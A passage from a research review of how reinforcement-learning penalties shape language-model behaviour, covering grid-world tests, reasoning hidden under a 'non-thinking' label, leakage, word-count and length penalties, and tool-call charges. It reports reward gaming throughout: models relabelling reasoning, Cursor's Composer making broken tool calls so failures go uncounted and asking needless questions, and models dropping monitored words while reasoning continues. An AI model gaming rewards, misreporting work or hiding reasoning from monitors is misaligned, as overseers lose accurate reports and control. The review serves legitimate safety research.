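It is unclear how far this carries over to language models. GRPO, the training method described earlier, is a policy-gradient method, and Langlois and Everitt tested only one method of that kind, REINFORCE. In their test, three actions earn 1, 0 and −1, and the supervisor favours whichever actions the policy makes least likely. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the best action but averaged −0.46 because the supervisor favoured the other two. The evolution strategy chose the worst action 65% of the time and averaged 0.55.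 Unlike any of the others, REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the best and the middle action, and it averaged −0.54. They left the explanation to future work.

### The old test worlds with language models

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned nine grid worlds of this kind into text that language models can read. Researchers have also used such worlds to test impact penalties. Some of the nine have a hidden score for what the designer wanted, separate from the reward the agent receives. Çağatan and Zhao tested four models from 2025 without training them, then used GRPO to train four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the worlds.

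In Boat Race, the agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction and is supposed to complete laps. GPT-5-mini ended up stepping on and off one arrow tile, and averaged a hidden score of 12.7. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and averaged 48.4. The models that Çağatan and Zhao trained all settled on the back-and-forth, whatever their size. The two largest earned a reward of about 22 but a hidden score near 0. Like the Mindstorms robot, they collected reward by alternating two moves, but they had no restriction to evade.

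The results without training are weak evidence of gaming, because the prompts described neither the goal nor the rewards. Çağatan and Zhao checked this by telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, well short of the 48.4 that the Thinking version reached without any instructions. They conclude that the missing goal was not the main problem, but stating it closed just over half of the gap between the two versions. The training results are more convincing, because the small models showed no comparable gap between reward and hidden score before training.

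Absent Supervisor is the simulated world most like a per-action penalty. A shortcut runs through a hazardous tile, and the agent loses reward for using it only when a supervisor is present. All four untrained models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present, so they were not responding to the penalty. After training, the 14-billion-parameter model reached a reward of about 40 but a hidden score of about 25. The agent can't choose when the supervisor is present, so it has no need to disguise or replace the action. It benefits from taking the shortcut when the penalty doesn't apply.

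Island Navigation does penalize a type of action, since every step subtracts 1 point. The agent must walk to a goal without entering the surrounding water, and reaching either one ends the episode. The untrained 2025 models almost always succeeded. The smaller models, up to 7 billion parameters, instead learned during training to walk into the water. They seem to have mistaken it for the goal, and the step penalty reinforced the mistake. An episode that ends in the water after 5 steps loses 5 points in step penalties, while one with 50 steps of wandering loses 50, so GRPO made the short episodes more likely. This is a harmful way of giving up rather than reclassification, because the agent never reaches the goal. In one training run at 14 billion parameters, the model learned to reach the goal, but in others at that size it did not.

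Çağatan and Zhao tried giving credit to individual steps rather than whole episodes, prompting the model to explore, showing it more of its own history and rewarding it for more varied output. None of these remedies stopped the models from settling on the same strategies, although the exploration prompt delayed it. They argue that a language model is competent enough to find a rewarding strategy almost immediately, so it never tries the safe one. Training can't reinforce behaviour that never occurs, which is also why the policy that seldom tried overwriting files seemed to respond so well to a penalty on deletion.

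Good scores could also be misleading. In the off-switch world, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high hidden score because it didn't resist interruption, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect and walked into it.

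## What happens when a language model is charged for written reasoning?

The best-measured case of reclassification comes from attempts to make language models write less. Many current models reason in writing before they answer, which helps on hard problems but wastes time and money on easy ones. Hybrid models therefore have a thinking mode, in which they write their reasoning between opening and closing markers before giving a solution, and a non-thinking mode, in which they give only the solution. When researchers gave a higher reward for correct answers in non-thinking mode, some models learned to signal that mode and then reason at length anyway.

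### A price that depends on the first token

In *Learning When to Think*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) wanted a model to decide for itself whether to reason, based on how hard the problem is. Their method, AutoThink, starts with models that learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 and that reason about every problem by default. It ends the prompt with the marker that opens the reasoning, followed by an ellipsis. Even before further training, this makes a model skip its reasoning some of the time, but no more often on easy problems than on hard ones. Tu and colleagues then used GRPO to train the model to skip it more often on the easy ones.

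A response counts as non-thinking if the model writes the closing marker first. A correct non-thinking answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In thinking mode, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing. Thinking therefore lowers the model's score by 1 point when its answer is right and raises it by 1 point when its answer is wrong.

Suppose thinking solves a problem 90% of the time, which scores 0.9 points on average. A direct answer that is right with probability q averages 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1 points, so it scores higher only if q is above about 63%. The designers wanted this trade-off because the model should think only when thinking adds a lot of accuracy.

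However, the model can also write the closing marker first and reason afterwards. If reasoning works equally well there, the response is still right 90% of the time but earns 3 × 0.9 − 1 = 1.7 points on average. Under these rewards, relabelling is worthwhile on any problem the model solves more than half the time with reasoning.

On their own, the four rewards made early training unstable, and the model could drift towards always thinking or never thinking. The first of AutoThink's three training stages therefore lowers the rewards for whichever mode is too common in a batch. In a typical setting, if 75% of a batch is in thinking mode, a correct thinking response earns only 0.5 points and a wrong one loses 0.5. This adjustment also classifies responses by their first token, so relabelling increases the reward more when thinking is common.

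### Reasoning under the non-thinking label

*Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the length of a first-stage AutoThink model's responses on AIME24, a set of 30 hard problems from a 2024 mathematics contest. Its thinking responses averaged 11,976 tokens, and its supposedly non-thinking ones averaged 10,845. In one example, the model closed its reasoning section immediately, went on writing with "Wait" and "Alternatively", and then closed the section a second time before giving the correct answer.

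This meets all three conditions for reclassification. The reward depends on a label, reasoning after the marker serves the same purpose as reasoning before it, and the extra tokens still take time and cost money. The model changes only the label, which it writes itself. Tu and colleagues list this problem as a limitation of their method.

AIME24 is the worst case, though. On AMC23, an easier contest, the same model's responses averaged 3,980 tokens in non-thinking mode and 10,114 in thinking mode. The model also chooses when to use each mode, so the two averages may cover different problems. And because it solved only about 27% of AIME24, relabelling would probably have lowered its score there under the training rewards. It may have learned to relabel on easier training problems, where doing so raised its reward, and then continued on AIME24.

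A training run by Gan and colleagues shows more clearly how the habit develops. They used AutoThink's four rewards and added nothing to stop relabelling. On three test sets, words typical of reasoning, such as "Wait", appeared in 3.9% of the non-thinking responses after 100 training steps, 17.9% after 300 and 94.2% after 500.

### From one cap to a cap for each question

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, approached the price from another side. They wanted as many non-thinking responses as possible without any loss of accuracy, and turned that requirement into a score for each response:

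correctness + δ (if the response starts with the closing marker) − the original model's accuracy on the problem.

Correctness is 1 or 0, and δ is a bonus for skipping the reasoning. With the default δ of 0.05, training favours a direct answer if skipping the reasoning lowers accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. The original model almost never skipped its reasoning, so Zhang and colleagues made half of the training responses start with the closing marker, which let the model learn from both modes.

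A model that relabelled its reasoning as non-thinking would receive the bonus on every problem, even when its answer was wrong. AdaptThink therefore gives non-thinking responses a lower token limit than thinking ones. Gan and colleagues found that this helped only partly, and they blame using the same limit for every question.

A single token limit can't always block reasoning while allowing direct solutions, because some direct solutions are long. Suppose an easy problem takes 100 tokens to answer directly and 600 with reasoning, while a hard one takes 900 tokens even without reasoning. The limit would have to be below 600 to stop the model from reasoning on the easy problem, but at least 900 to allow a direct solution to the hard one.

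Gan and colleagues set a separate limit for each question, using the model's own thinking responses as a guide. In those responses, a solution follows the closing marker. Models of this type have learned to put only the necessary steps and the answer there, so its length is a reasonable estimate of how long a direct answer should be. The limit for a question is

cap = ω × the average number of tokens after the closing marker in thinking responses to that question.

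They set ω to 2, so that a direct answer slightly longer than average doesn't count as hidden reasoning. If no response in the group used thinking mode, the cap is 1,000 tokens. The rewards are then:

| Response | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 1 | 0 |
| Non-thinking, within the cap | 2 | −1 |
| Non-thinking, over the cap | −2 | −2 |

If three thinking responses contain solutions of 400, 500 and 600 tokens, the cap is 1,000. A model that writes the closing marker and then reasons for 10,000 tokens loses 2 points even if it reaches the right answer. The same reasoning in thinking mode would have earned 1 point, so the model now scores higher if it labels its reasoning correctly.

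The model can still hide some reasoning, since a response can be twice as long as a normal solution without any penalty. The model could also raise this cap by writing longer solutions in thinking mode. However, the higher cap would help only the non-thinking rollouts in the same group, so GRPO would not directly reinforce the longer solution.

Gan and colleagues compared the methods on AIME24, using models that all started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model:

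| Training method | Tokens, labelled non-thinking | Tokens, labelled thinking | Share labelled non-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoThink, first stage | 10,845 | 11,976 | 22.8% |
| AutoThink, final stage | 4,537 | 10,655 | 13.3% |
| AdaptThink, no bonus | 5,468 | 10,536 | 11.3% |
| AdaptThink, bonus of 0.05 | 4,076 | 11,137 | 44.2% |
| Cap for each question | 995 | 8,633 | 1.7% |

With the per-question cap, non-thinking responses were short, and on each of the five test sets, fewer than 10% contained typical reasoning words. Average accuracy across those sets rose from 37.0% for the original model to 41.0%, while the average response shrank from 12,736 tokens to 5,893.

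The model skipped the reasoning in only 1.7% of its AIME24 responses, so this accounted for little of the saving there. Its thinking responses were about half as long as the original model's 16,865 tokens, although the reward did not penalize their length. One likely cause is that training allowed at most about 16,000 tokens, so a model that reasoned for longer could run out of tokens before answering. The cap stopped the relabelling, but on hard problems the model mostly went back to reasoning in thinking mode. It skipped the reasoning more often on easier problems, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained the same way did so on 58.3% of one test set.

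Another approach is to teach the model what each mode looks like before applying any reward. Thinkless, a method that does this, had even shorter non-thinking responses in Gan and colleagues' comparison, averaging 402 tokens. But it used about two million examples, roughly 50 times as many as the reinforcement learning used, and a much larger model had to write them.

AdaptThink's bonus for starting a response with the closing marker may not cause all the hidden reasoning. In the version with no bonus, non-thinking responses on AIME24 averaged 5,468 tokens, more than in the version with the full bonus.

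### The same behaviour without a price

Models can also reason in non-thinking responses even when thinking isn't penalized, which researchers call leakage. AutoThink, AdaptThink with a positive bonus and the per-question cap all reward the non-thinking label, so a model can gain by misusing it. The leakage experiments have no such reward, so they don't meet the first condition for reclassification, but they show how much hidden reasoning to expect without a penalty.

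*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested released Qwen3 models with thinking switched off. On AIME24, the 8-billion-parameter version wrote 4,062 tokens per response, compared with 1,729 for an older model of similar size that had no thinking mode. A second language model, used as a judge, found reasoning in 92 to 100% of the non-thinking responses from three sizes of Qwen3. That figure may overstate how much thinking leaks into the responses, because the paper's example prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning and the judge could count an ordinary worked solution as reasoning.

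Wang and colleagues also trained hybrid models on examples of both thinking and non-thinking responses, again with no penalty for thinking. Less reasoning leaked into non-thinking responses when the researchers used more data, took the examples for each mode from different questions, raised the share of non-thinking examples and taught reasoning first. On 500 mathematics problems, these changes together cut the average non-thinking response from 1,085 tokens to 585.

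Largely the same group then changed the model itself. In *Path-Lock Expert*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each mode its own copy of part of the network, so that training on one mode would not directly alter the other's copy. Compared with ordinary training on the same data, this cut a 4-billion-parameter model's non-thinking responses on AIME24 from 8,665 tokens to 4,101, which still leaves room for a lot of reasoning. Accuracy rose from 35.3% to 44.7%.

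Reinforcement learning can bring reasoning back even if the model trains only in non-thinking mode. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models this way, using a prompt that contained an empty reasoning block and a reward that depended only on whether the final answer was correct. As the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on contest problems rose from 17% to 43%, its responses grew from about 2,700 tokens to 7,200, and its average use of words such as "wait" rose from 1.3 to 13.0 per response.

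Zhu and colleagues then exaggerated the effect of training by tripling the changes it had made to the model's weights. About half of the responses then had a closing marker near the end, where it would appear in thinking mode, although the model had not opened a reasoning block. The AutoThink example with two closing markers looks much the same.

### How much of the improvement comes from leakage?

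A model that gets better in non-thinking mode may have learned a new way to solve problems, or it may have started to use the reasoning it already had in thinking mode. Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, tried to distinguish these two explanations in three hybrid models. They trained the models only in non-thinking mode, without penalizing thinking.

They first recorded each untrained model's activations, the internal numbers that it computes as it writes. The difference between the averages for the two modes gave them a direction from non-thinking towards thinking. Successful training generally moved the non-thinking activations in this direction. Liu and Honavar then subtracted that movement while the trained model was answering, and measured how much accuracy it lost:

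leakage ratio = accuracy lost through the subtraction ÷ accuracy gained in training.

For example, if training raises accuracy from 20% to 40% and the subtraction lowers it to 30%, the ratio is 50%. The ratio ranged from 42% to 79% across nine trained versions of the three models, and was around 50% for GRPO.

Two further tests suggest that this movement caused much of the gain. Pushing the untrained models in the same direction, without changing their weights, recovered 92 to 110% of the best trained version's improvement. Subtracting a random direction from the trained models had almost no effect, so the loss of accuracy was not just from disturbing the activations.

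Liu and Honavar examined 15 versions, but the range covers only the nine that had improved and had moved towards thinking. All the test problems came from mathematics contests. Some of the gain left after the subtraction may also be leakage, since a single direction might not capture all the leakage.

Zhu and colleagues got a similar result with a different method. They replaced a small part of the trained 8-billion-parameter model's activations with the original model's values. Accuracy fell from 41.1% to 24.4%, a loss of 75% of the gain from training, and responses became much shorter. Replacing a part of the same size, chosen for a different reason, removed 22% of the gain.

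Zhu and colleagues also looked for the cause in the training signal. Among responses to the same question, the correct ones looked slightly more like thinking-mode text than the wrong ones did. A single GRPO update that rewarded correct answers moved the model towards thinking mode, and this shift disappeared when they shuffled the rewards within each group. Rewarding correct answers was therefore enough to encourage reasoning, even in a mode meant to do without it.

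This affects how to interpret the runs that did penalize thinking. Under AutoThink's rewards, 94.2% of non-thinking responses came to contain reasoning words. The extra point for the non-thinking label is one possible cause, but the reward for being correct also encouraged reasoning after the marker. An otherwise identical run with equal rewards for both modes would show how much the extra point contributed. The extra point does help explain why the models chose the non-thinking label, because they could have used thinking mode at any time, unlike the models that Zhu and colleagues trained.

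### What does a falling word count prove?

The coding model Mellum 2, from the software company JetBrains, shows what can happen when developers penalize signs of reasoning. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev et al., 2026) describes how the version meant to answer briefly began to reason in the middle of its answers during reinforcement learning. The developers had not yet penalized this kind of reasoning, so it began as leakage rather than as a response to a penalty.

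They then penalized words such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm". The more of these words a correct response contained, the more of its reward it lost, with three levels of reduction. Near the end of training, mathematics responses averaged 7.3 such words in a run without the penalty and 0.6 in the run with it.

The model could have achieved this by reasoning less, or by reasoning just as much without the listed words. The second would be reclassification, because the model would still use as much computation. The count of listed words is the same in both cases, but the model's responses should be shorter if it reasoned less.

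Kojic and colleagues also report the number of these words per 1,000 characters, which fell from 0.75 to 0.21. Dividing the average number of these words per response by this rate suggests that the average response shrank from about 9,700 characters to 2,900. The estimate is rough because it treats averages as if they described one typical response, but a drop of about 70% suggests that the model wrote less and did not merely avoid certain words. The count can't show whether the remaining text contains reasoning phrased differently.

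In other models, too, the number of reflective words is only loosely tied to the amount of text. *Path-Lock Expert* reports that the released Qwen3-4B averaged 12,506 tokens and 0.17 reflective words per non-thinking response on AIME24, while a retrained version averaged 8,665 tokens and 6.01 reflective words. A penalty on those words would have fallen mainly on the model with the shorter responses. When Wang and colleagues had a judge examine Qwen3-8B's non-thinking responses on AIME24, it found reasoning in 98% of them, although the whole set contained just 24 reflective words.

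The count is more informative when it doesn't affect the reward, as in the experiments by Gan and colleagues. Once a model is rewarded for avoiding certain words, a designer needs other evidence, such as the length of its responses or its accuracy on problems that it can't solve without reasoning. More generally, penalizing a model for mentioning a behaviour in its written reasoning can lead it to stop mentioning the behaviour while continuing it.

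### Length penalties and what reasoning reveals

Penalizing length avoids the problem of labels, because every token counts wherever it appears. AutoThink's final stage comes close to this by lowering the reward for a correct response that is long compared with other correct responses to the same problem. According to Gan and colleagues, the model's non-thinking responses on AIME24 averaged 7,870 tokens before this stage and 4,537 after it.

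Developers can read a model's written reasoning for signs that it is cheating or deceiving someone, but a model under pressure to be brief might leave those signs out. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* lists length penalties as one reason to expect that written reasoning will become harder to monitor, though this is a prediction, not an experimental result.

Experiments in 2026 gave conflicting results. In some, length penalties made reasoning less useful for monitoring. In others, small models answered multiple-choice questions with a planted hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. When the hint changed their answer, models were more likely to state in their reasoning that they had relied on it after training with a length penalty, even when comparing responses of similar length.

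Part of the disagreement comes from how openness is measured. Earlier work searched the reasoning for words from the hint and found that length penalties made them rarer. But a model can mention the professor's opinion, say it will think for itself and then choose the professor's answer. A keyword search would classify this reasoning as open, but a test of whether the model admits to relying on the hint would not.

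A model that discloses hints more often may still leave other things out of its written reasoning. One model trained with a length penalty sometimes omitted parts of a program that it was supposed to return in full. This saved tokens, and the model's written reasoning gave no sign of a decision to omit code.

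## What do agents do when tool calls or edits are charged?

An agent that calls tools and edits files has more ways to avoid a penalty than a model that only writes text. It can make a defective call, ask a question instead of acting, or answer without looking anything up. The first two happened in a commercial product, and the third is the main worry in research on tool-call penalties.

### Broken calls and needless questions

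In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe two cases from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. The company trains its coding model, Composer, partly on live use. It releases a version, turns users' responses into rewards and updates the model as often as every five hours.

Cursor's model Composer often has to call tools to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so a failed attempt didn't count against Composer if it included one. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

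Suppose a success earns 1 point, a failure loses 1 and a discarded attempt counts as 0. A real attempt that succeeds with probability p averages 2p − 1 points, so making a broken call, which gets the attempt discarded, scores better whenever p is below 1/2. Training can encourage broken calls even though it never reinforces a discarded attempt. Each penalized failure makes the valid calls in it less likely, which makes broken calls more likely, and these are never penalized because the attempts containing them are discarded.

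Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures. The user got no working code either way, so the behaviour did little more than move a failure into a category that didn't count.

In the other case, part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so a bad edit could lower its reward but a clarifying question could not. It started to ask questions instead of making risky edits. A little of this was welcome, because Cursor wants questions when a request is ambiguous. However, a quirk in the reward function kept the incentive from ever reversing, and without a correction the editing rate would have dropped steeply. The post doesn't explain the quirk. A reward that deducted points for bad edits and gave none for good ones would have this effect, because a question would then have a higher expected reward than any edit that carried some risk.

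Asking a question is somewhere between deferring and giving up, because the user doesn't have the code change yet and may not get it even after answering.

Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilized the editing rate. The post doesn't describe the new reward or how the company discovered the broken calls, which would have been harder to see because the examples containing them were missing from the training data. Cursor charts the editing rate over time but gives no figures for the number of broken calls or unnecessary questions. Jackson and colleagues write as if Composer broke the calls deliberately, although the incentive alone would be enough to cause this.

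Cursor argues that live training makes such behaviour easier to catch than simulation does. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users notice when their work isn't done. Their dissatisfaction helps only if it affects the reward, and with the broken calls, Cursor's own filter removed it before it could.

### A price on every call

Models trained only to give correct answers tend to call tools more often than they need to. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, tried to correct this with a method called OTC-PO, which uses the reward

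correctness × tool factor.

Correctness is 1 or 0. In the version built on GRPO, the tool factor compares m, the number of calls in a rollout, with n, the fewest calls in any correct rollout found so far for the same question. If n is above zero, the factor simplifies to

sin(π × m / (m + n)).

This equals 1 when m matches n, 0.87 at twice as many calls and 0.71 at three times as many. If some rollout has answered correctly without any calls, n is zero and the factor becomes

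cos(π × m / (2m + c)),

where c is the maximum number of calls allowed. With the maximum of four that OTC-PO used for search, a correct answer earns 1 without a search, 0.87 with one search and 0.5 with four.

Wang and colleagues multiplied the reward for a correct answer by the reward for making fewer tool calls, so a wrong answer received no reward, however few calls the model made. When they added the two rewards instead, the model could raise its score by making fewer calls without answering correctly.

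Even the multiplied reward can favour a less accurate policy. Suppose four searches lead to the right answer 60% of the time, while answering from memory is right 35% of the time. One correct answer from memory sets n to zero. Searching then averages 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 points and memory averages 0.35, so the policy earns more by answering from memory, even though this lowers its accuracy by 25 percentage points. OTC-PO's theoretical argument that accuracy is preserved applies to an ideal policy that answers every question correctly, and such a policy never has to choose between accuracy and reward.

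The method's measured results were mostly good. In a version that uses PPO, an older training algorithm, a 7-billion-parameter model cut its searches on one set of factual questions from 3.28 to 1.04 per question, and its accuracy barely changed, from 44.9% to 44.6%. A 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell more, from 40.3% to 35.5%, as its searches fell from 1.74 to 1.01.

In a later attempt to reproduce OTC-PO, Ye and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model with the method, and its tool calls fell to 0.01 per rollout after step 300. In a longer run of 1,000 steps, the model again stopped calling tools, and its success rate in training fell. Models with 4 and 9 billion parameters did not collapse. The higher learning rate used for the 27-billion-parameter runs may have contributed, but the group's own method used the same rate at that size and did not collapse.

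A policy that has stopped calling tools has trouble starting again, because GRPO can't reinforce calls that never occur.

### Which calls were wasteful?

Before designing an alternative, Ye and colleagues examined 221 attempts by two Qwen3.5 models at GAIA, a set of long tasks that require search and other tools. A separate language model judged whether each tool call could be deleted or merged into a neighbouring one without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer. It found at least one removable call in 183 attempts (82.8%). Those attempts averaged 5.7 removable calls each, and 68.0% of all calls were removable.

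The waste took three forms, and a single attempt could show more than one:

| Form of waste | Share of the 183 attempts | Wrong answers in those attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that returned nothing new | 90.7% | 42.2% |
| Repeats of an earlier call | 63.4% | 68.1% |
| Useful clues left unused | 41.5% | 73.7% |

A flat charge per call fully covers only the most common form of inefficient tool use, which was also the least associated with wrong answers. It penalizes a repeated call no more than a productive one, and it can't penalize a model for ignoring a clue. In one attempt, a link to the table the model needed appeared in six sets of search results. The model never opened it and used up its 20 calls, only five of which advanced the task.

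The error rates don't show that waste caused the mistakes, since a hard question can lead to both. The labels also depend on the judge. In a later batch, a mechanical test for near-duplicates flagged 1,307 calls, and the judge had marked 99.8% of them as removable. This suggests that the judge identifies repeats reliably, but repeats are the easiest form of waste to recognize.

### A charge for missing evidence

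The group's method, CARE-PO, keeps the idea of multiplying the value of the outcome by an efficiency factor:

reward = value × [1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ(1 − u))]

The value is 1 for a correct answer. For a wrong one it is the share of the necessary evidence that the agent gathered, multiplied by a number below one third. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so the efficiency factor stays between 0.5 and 1.5, and a wrong answer can never earn more than a correct one. The cost, u, is

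u = charged calls ÷ reference budget + share of evidence missing.

A language model sets the reference budget by reducing a known successful attempt at the task to its essential steps. The number of steps becomes the budget, and the facts those steps need from tools become a checklist of evidence. A second prompt checks the estimate. All of this happens before training. The budgets for the training tasks ranged from three to five calls.

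In OTC-PO, the standard n comes from the policy's own rollouts and can only fall, so it gets stricter whenever the policy finds a shorter route, while a fixed budget stays the same. If the budget estimate is wrong, that changes how much an extra call lowers the score, but fewer calls still score higher for the same outcome and evidence.

With a budget of four calls and γ set to 1, the rewards are:

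| Attempt | Evidence gathered | u | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2 calls | All | 0.5 | 1.23 |
| Correct, 4 calls | All | 1 | 1.00 |
| Correct, 8 different calls | All | 2 | 0.62 |
| Correct, no calls | None | 1 | 1.00 |
| Wrong, no calls | None | 1 | 0 |

A correct answer from memory scores the same as one that used the whole budget, and less than one that found all the evidence efficiently. In the earlier example, the policy now does better by searching. Four searches that gather all the evidence and lead to a correct answer 60% of the time average at least 0.60 points, compared with 0.35 for answering from memory.

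Missing evidence is a consequence of skipping a search, so penalizing it makes skipping less attractive. But this also penalizes a model that knows the answer without searching. And the penalty depends only on whether a fact appeared in the tool results, so a model could retrieve the fact, ignore it and still avoid the penalty.

CARE-PO also guards against a collapse by adding the known successful attempt to each group of eight rollouts as a ninth member. If the other eight make no calls and fail, the ninth raises the group's average, so GRPO makes their behaviour less likely. In most groups the ninth member scores below average, and a rule then stops it from affecting the policy directly.

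Finally, γ controls how heavily each call is penalized, and its value depends on a tag in the prompt that sets effort to low or high. The person who deploys the model can therefore choose between two settings of a single trained model.

### What CARE-PO achieved

On 165 GAIA questions, the average success rates and calls per question were:

| Model size | Untrained | OTC-PO | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
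|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 27.5%, 8.27 calls | 28.1%, 4.14 calls | 31.9%, 5.01 calls | 31.9%, 7.60 calls |
| 9 billion | 40.2%, 8.26 calls | 40.6%, 5.01 calls | 39.8%, 3.42 calls | 43.8%, 4.44 calls |
| 27 billion | 51.3%, 10.66 calls | 52.1%, 5.57 calls | 57.4%, 5.20 calls | 54.7%, 6.12 calls |

The OTC-PO result at 27 billion parameters comes from a version saved before the collapse. All six CARE-PO settings reduced the number of calls, and five of them also raised the success rate. In the sixth, the 9-billion-parameter model at low effort, the success rate was not statistically different from the untrained model's.

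At low effort, that model generated 45% fewer tokens than before training and processed 67% less text in total, so it did not make up for its missing calls by writing more. More than half of the reduction in calls came from attempts that used to reach the 20-call limit. Nearly all of those attempts had ended in a wrong answer, and their share fell from 15.6% of all attempts to 1.4%.

However, the judge classified 21% of the calls that disappeared as necessary. On four other sets of questions, most of which need only two linked facts, there was little waste to remove. The 9-billion-parameter model therefore cut useful calls and lost accuracy on all four sets at both effort settings. On one of them, 2Wiki, its success rate fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at low effort and to 70.4% at high effort. The 4- and 27-billion-parameter models had no significant losses on these sets.

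It is unclear which part of CARE-PO prevented the collapse. When Ye and colleagues removed the charge for missing evidence but kept the partial credit, the 9-billion-parameter model's success rate was almost unchanged at 39.6%. Its calls rose from 3.42 to 4.00, and the whole increase came from attempts that ended in wrong answers, so the charge wasn't keeping the number of calls up in that model. But that model hadn't collapsed under OTC-PO either, so a test at 27 billion parameters would be more informative.

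### Charging only when the question is easy

Another approach is to penalize tool calls only where the model can probably do without them. *AdaTIR* (Fang and Sun, 2026) explains why even a small penalty can have a large effect. The standard form of GRPO divides each rollout's difference from the group's average reward by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 16 rollouts all answer correctly, and only one of them uses a tool. The penalty is then the only difference between their rewards. After the division, the rollout that used the tool gets a score of about −3.9, whether the penalty was a tenth of a point or a thousandth, so reducing the penalty doesn't stop training from discouraging that correct answer.

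AdaTIR penalizes tool calls only in correct answers, and only if more than 20% of the rollouts in a group solved the question. It calculates the credit for accuracy and the penalty for calls separately, then limits the penalty so that it can't outweigh the credit. If every rollout is correct, the penalty has almost no effect.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way made 0.02 calls per problem on grade-school mathematics questions, compared with 0.83 for ordinary GRPO, and its accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.8%. On the harder AIME 2024, its calls fell only from 2.02 to 1.45, and accuracy rose from 33.8% to 37.1%. In a separate test on a smaller model, Fang and Sun removed the limit on the charge. Calls on AIME 2025 fell from 0.97 to 0.27, and accuracy fell from 26.7% to 20.0%, equivalent to two of the contest's 30 problems. Accuracy stayed at 26.7% when the limit was in place.

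*Learning When Not to Act* tackles a gap in the evidence that training provides. If nearly every rollout uses a tool, the group can't reveal whether the model needed it. The method therefore disables tools in at least two of every 16 rollouts. It then multiplies the reward by

d + (1 − d) × exp(−extra calls),

where d is the share of the group that failed, and extra calls are those beyond the fewest in any correct rollout. If three quarters of the group succeed, one extra call reduces the reward for a correct answer by 47%. If only one rollout in 16 succeeds, it reduces it by 4%.

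The results depended on the type of tool. With a 7-billion-parameter model, average calls on questions that needed searches fell from 2.87 under ordinary GRPO to 2.08, and scores improved. On mathematics, calls rose slightly, from 0.96 to 0.99. The model still made about one call per grade-school problem, although the untrained version had solved 90.2% of those problems with no tools. AdaTIR started from the same model and reached similar accuracy with almost no calls, so nearly all of these calls were probably unnecessary. The tool-free rollouts used a prompt that prohibited tools, so the model may not have learned to skip them under its normal prompt.

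### Is answering from memory thrift or an escape?

If a designer penalizes searches to save money, a correct answer from memory is the intended result. It would be an escape if the agent skipped the search but created expense elsewhere, for example by writing pages of extra reasoning or giving unreliable answers that a person has to check and redo.

The extra reasoning does not seem to have happened in these experiments. Models generated less text as they made fewer calls under CARE-PO, and their responses became shorter under OTC-PO. *Learning When Not to Act* also reports fewer tokens than ordinary GRPO. When the penalties caused problems, the model mostly lost accuracy because it had stopped looking things up, which is closer to skipping the work than to reclassifying it. Because the experiments used questions with known answers, they can't show how much checking a user would have to do.

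A drop in tool calls is not evidence of an escape either. In *OpenThinkIMG* (2025), the tool calls of a model that works with images fell during training from about 0.63 per example to between 0.10 and 0.12. The paper describes the pressure against unnecessary calls as implicit, and suggests that the model learned to call a tool mainly when it helped.

A more direct test is to take the tools away. If the policy has learned to do the work itself, it should do better without tools than a policy trained without the penalty. In Fang and Sun's version of this test, their model beat the one trained with ordinary GRPO by 4.8 percentage points on AIME 2024.

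Their error analysis shows that the new model sometimes fails to use a tool when it needs one. Among problems that only one of the two models got wrong, this mistake explained 32.8% of the ordinary model's failures on grade-school mathematics and 91.6% of the new model's. On AIME the shares were 8.1% and 26.5%. A larger share doesn't necessarily mean the mistake became more frequent, and on grade-school problems the new model made fewer errors overall. Still, a tool could easily have prevented some of the failures. One problem, about a game in which players remove one or four tokens from a stack, could have been solved with a short program, but the model analysed the positions by hand, misjudged the third and built a false pattern on it.

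The right penalty also depends on what the designer wants from a search. In legal or medical research, a correct answer may be of little use without a source. Memory is then a poor substitute for searching, even if it is accurate and efficient, and penalizing only searches encourages the agent to rely on it. CARE-PO's penalty for missing evidence suits this kind of research better than it suits a quiz.

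### When calls earn a reward

Rewarding an agent for using tools creates the opposite problem, in which it makes calls that contribute nothing. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (Guo, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple case in CodeVision, a system that answers questions about images and can write code to rotate, flip or crop them. Rewarding only correct answers gave too sparse a signal, so training also rewarded CodeVision for using the tools each image required. For crops, it rewarded every improvement in how well the cropped area matched the target.

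Some models kept cropping after they had found the answer, to gain a little more overlap. Others tried rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees in turn, which guaranteed that one rotation would earn the reward. In one example, the model turned the image upright on its first attempt, then kept rotating it and got the answer wrong.

Guo and colleagues penalized taking more than one turn beyond the number of required tools, reaching the right answer with a crop that missed the relevant area, and rotating or flipping an image that needed no tools. Without these penalties, accuracy fell from 83.7% to 71.2% on a test of small visual details and from 60.1% to 55.9% on their own test, which requires several tools per question. Removing the reward for using tools lowered accuracy on the second test more, to 50.7%, so rewarding tool use was worthwhile despite the abuse.

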